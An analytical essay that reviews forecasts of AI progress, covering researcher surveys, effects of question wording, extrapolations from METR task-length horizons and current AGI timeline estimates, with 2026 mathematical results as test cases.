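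Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033, so it is too early to judge their forecast. In 2017 the consultancy McKinsey gave 2027 as the earliest year in which machines might understand natural language as well as a median person. In 2023 it concluded that they already did. It also moved the midpoint of its range for automating half of all work activities from about 2055 to 2045.

### Dates for single tasks

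AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, from 2016, in which 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a clothes-shop assistant in under six years, and a machine to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in about 43 years.

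For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran a much bigger survey, of 2,778 researchers, in autumn 2023. Each task got about 250 estimates. A respondent might give a task a 10% chance of being feasible within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast.

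The survey put publishable theorems 22 years away, in 2045, and a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem 27 years away, in 2050. Three years after the survey, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis. A human mathematician guided the early work, so the machine arguably didn't do it alone. But the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do it within a year, so it is hard to maintain that the milestone is still decades away.

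Whether the theorem milestone has been met is less clear, because its full wording requires a machine that routinely proves such theorems on its own and also decides which ones to prove. Machines have produced individual theorems of that standard. One result that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It keeps the zeros of the zeta function a fixed distance from where they would make estimates of the number of primes least accurate. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Whether machines can choose good theorems is again a question of taste.

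A 50% date means the event is as likely to come before it as after it. In a well-calibrated survey, machines would master about half the tasks early, so one early arrival doesn't prove a forecast wrong. Judging the forecasts also means counting the tasks that are late. Ten years after the 2016 survey, robots fold towels in company demonstrations but fail at it in independent tests, so the laundry forecast was too early. Researchers knew by 2023 that some of their dates had been optimistic. Grace and colleagues found that for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 dates moved earlier, but 11 moved later even though ChatGPT had come out in between.

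Forecasts for the Riemann Hypothesis itself were also far too late. Mowshowitz reports that the expected date on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. When somebody asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05%. Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the news came as a huge surprise, and not just to well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus.

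A few people did expect it. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that a proof would arrive by the end of 2026, and won $200. In a post from July, a writer who calls himself Myk predicted the date as 21 November 2026, one day after the actual announcement. The same post predicted that the halting problem and Gödel's theorem would fall the following February, so his close guess is better explained by the number of people who post predictions than by foresight.

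| Made | Forecast | Expected wait in years | Actual wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 10 | 39 |
| 1965 | Machines can do any human work | 20 | Not yet, after 61 |
| 1997 | A computer beats people at Go | 100 or more | 19 |
| 2014 | A computer beats people at Go | About 10 | Under 2 |
| 2016 | A robot folds laundry like a shop assistant | Under 6 | Not clearly, after 10 |
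| 2017 | A machine understands language like a median person | At least 10 | 6, by McKinsey's own estimate |
| 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis are on the road | 1 | Not yet, after 7 |
| 2023 | A machine solves a Millennium-type problem | 27 | 3 |

The forecasts whose dates were too late concern games, text and proofs, while most of those whose dates were too early concern physical work or all work at once. Chess is the exception, since its results are easy to check and it still took four times as long as Simon and Newell expected. These eight forecasts are also a poor sample because they became famous, and people remember confident forecasts that proved wrong.

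Short-range forecasts give a more systematic record, and it is mixed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, instead predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the combined forecast of people who took its 2025 survey was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too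 high on how much the public would care.

### How wording moves the date

Respondents to the 2023 survey also forecast when machines would match people at everything, each answering one of two questions. Some gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to every occupation. Both questions include manual work and concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

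Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task, and perhaps sooner, because some tasks belong to no occupation. Yet respondents gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

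They don't know what caused the gap but suggest several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) could be automated, and think of one that would be among the last. Picturing a surgeon may make the automation of all occupations seem further off. Some respondents may also have estimated when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, despite the instructions. Also, only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

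A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The first group's answers put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

Forecasts changed little even when the target was much easier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machines had to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents put that at 2060. The forecasts for machines doing every task were 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. If respondents were working out dates from the definitions, they should have given the easier target an earlier date.

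Survey results also depend on who answers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that in an influential survey from 2012 and 2013, 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and only 29 were among the most cited researchers in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection and framing among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

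A report can also misstate what a forecaster's answer means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the description after a critic objected. The two can be very different. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest a slower scenario, they would all think it almost impossible for "rapid" to win the vote.

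A single date from one of these surveys is therefore not very informative, and comparing dates from different surveys can be misleading. Changes over time in the answers to the same question are more useful. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people take. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure. An 80% horizon of two hours means the model would succeed four times in five on tasks that take a person two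 hours, however long the model takes.

METR estimated a 50% success horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and it has doubled faster since 2024. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated the current doubling time at four to four and a half months.

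If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, it will reach H after

t = d × log₂(H / H₀)

months. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a starting point, an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. To reach eight hours, a working day, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 5.3, which takes 2.4 doublings. At four months each, that is just under ten months, or February 2027. At seven months each it is 17 months, or September 2027.

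The institute asked its forecasters when that would happen. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. The same experts had predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time gives. For the horizon to grow from there to only eight hours in 2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen to between two and a half and three and a half years. The experts may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, or most of them may never have done the calculation.

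Longer extrapolations depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. In April, Kokotajlo thought that an 80% horizon of one year would be enough for a company to prefer AI to all its human software engineers. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching that horizon would take 10.4 more doublings, which would end in late 2029 if each took four months and in 2032 if each took seven. His median forecast was mid-2028, so he must have expected the doublings to get faster.

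By August the same forecasters were openly unhappy with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they wrote that nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will speed up. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable, because its current task set has too few long tasks. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, by repeatedly doubling the part of the speed-up above one. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI would work twice as fast after one doubling and three times as fast after the next.

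Horizons measure the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and only tasks of a particular kind, but people sometimes read a trend in horizons as a trend in overall capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, says that a doubling every seven months makes AI systems over three times more capable each year, though the figure describes the length of those tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued in November 2026 that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to score them. Using data that OpenAI had released about work inside the company, he found that the 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. He had little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so the slower growth may not hold everywhere.

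A horizon can't be measured for tasks that nobody can check, because there is no agreed standard of success. Human time is also a poor guide to how hard such tasks are for a machine. An experienced editor may take ten minutes to decide whether a manuscript is worth publishing. That is far inside the horizon of any recent model, but the decision may be harder for a machine than ten hours of programming. Automatic rewards probably also contributed to the rapid growth in horizons, and they work for code but not for choosing manuscripts.

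Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers the possibility that models that can solve the hardest math problems will still struggle to plan a wedding. Progress could also be faster than the trend suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved abruptly once people prompted them to work step by step.

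### The forecasts as they stand

The main current forecasts are for different things:

| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen | Manual work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, answers from December 2024 | 2042 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No |
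| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | One system passes a long conversation test and exams, writes programs and assembles a model car | A little |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | No |

The 2050 date assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert on the panel considered only 80% likely. Because 2050 is the midpoint under that assumption, the chance of the milestone arriving by then is roughly half of 80%, or 40%, rather than 50%. The superforecasters' midpoint under the same assumption was 2047.

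Strangely, a panel that left out manual work gave a later date than a survey that included it. The panel's 90th-percentile bar may explain a small part of this. But given the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations, the later date is not good evidence that the institute's experts are more pessimistic about machines than AI Impacts' respondents. In AI Futures Project's 2025 survey, the median date for AI to beat humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

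Metaculus's forecast has moved the most. Its users' median date for the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, so the forecast has come 30 years closer in six years. For a "weakly general" system, which doesn't have to handle objects, the forecast made in July was August 2028.

The AI Futures Project's date is the earliest and is for the narrowest milestone. In August, Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines in the group, still put the midpoint for an AI that could replace human AI researchers at the end of 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that all of them now thought it likely in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before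 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), mostly thanks to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic blacked out the analysis of possible bottlenecks in METR's report, so outsiders can't judge how long the speed-up might last.

All of these forecasts were made before the Riemann proof. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was among the first to revise a forecast afterwards, raising his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Legg usually uses "AGI" to mean a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can, which leaves out manual work. The betting market price for someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week. Mowshowitz thinks that was an overreaction, but that the earlier 5% was too low.

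A mathematical proof should change a forecast about all cognitive work only as far as that work resembles mathematics. Inc. Russia points out that physics, chemistry and biology also need real experiments, which AI can't shorten. A proof is therefore strong evidence about checkable tasks but much weaker evidence about laboratory work or editing.

### Did forecasters assume that machines must work as people do?

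Susskind blames the economists' wrong forecasts on an assumption that a machine must follow the same rules as a person. To explain a particular wrong forecast this way, you would need to show that the forecaster made this assumption and that the machine later succeeded by other means.

The economists' published reasons are good evidence that they made the assumption. Levy and Murnane doubted that anyone could find rules to replicate the driver's behaviour. Waymo's cars now make the turn with lidar and detailed maps, which people don't use, though nobody knows how closely the cars' trained networks resemble a driver's judgment.

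The Go forecasts fit less well. The 1997 article that quoted Hut said a good Go program would need to recognise subtle patterns and draw on something like human intuition. AlphaGo's networks arguably did both, so the article may have been right about what Go required but wrong about how long it would take to build. Coulom did not assume that a program had to think like a person, since his own judged positions by half-random play, which no person does. He misjudged the date because a new method outperformed the one he knew.

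Simon does not fit the diagnosis well. He and Newell expected machines to solve problems as people do, and they modelled their programs on human methods. They were too optimistic about how soon they would succeed, partly because they thought they understood those methods.

The researchers surveyed gave dates without reasons, so nobody knows what they assumed. Most of them worked in machine learning, so they are very unlikely to have thought that someone must write down the rules first. Nobody knows whether Claude reached the Riemann proof the way a human would, so the second half of the test fails too.

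*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* offers a different explanation, that people expect change to follow a straight line when it is exponential. The forecasts of METR's horizon give this some support. A straight line from 1.5 hours in April 2026 through the superforecasters' 3.5 hours at the end of the year reaches eight hours in the summer of 2028, the year they forecast. The experts' forecast of 2030 is later than even a straight line would give. But this explanation can't account for Simon, Musk or the laundry, where people expected too much too soon.

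A subtler version of Susskind's diagnosis might explain both kinds of error. Forecasters may accept that a machine can work in its own way and still judge how hard a task will be for it by how hard the task is for people. In 2016, respondents put folding a shirt, which nearly anyone can do, less than six years away, and proving a theorem worth publishing, which almost nobody can do, 43 years away. The first forecast was too early and the second was probably too late. Forecasters didn't rely on human difficulty alone, though. In 2023, researchers expected machines to write a hit song within ten years but to take 17 to be able to wire a new house, even though far more people can wire a house than write a hit.
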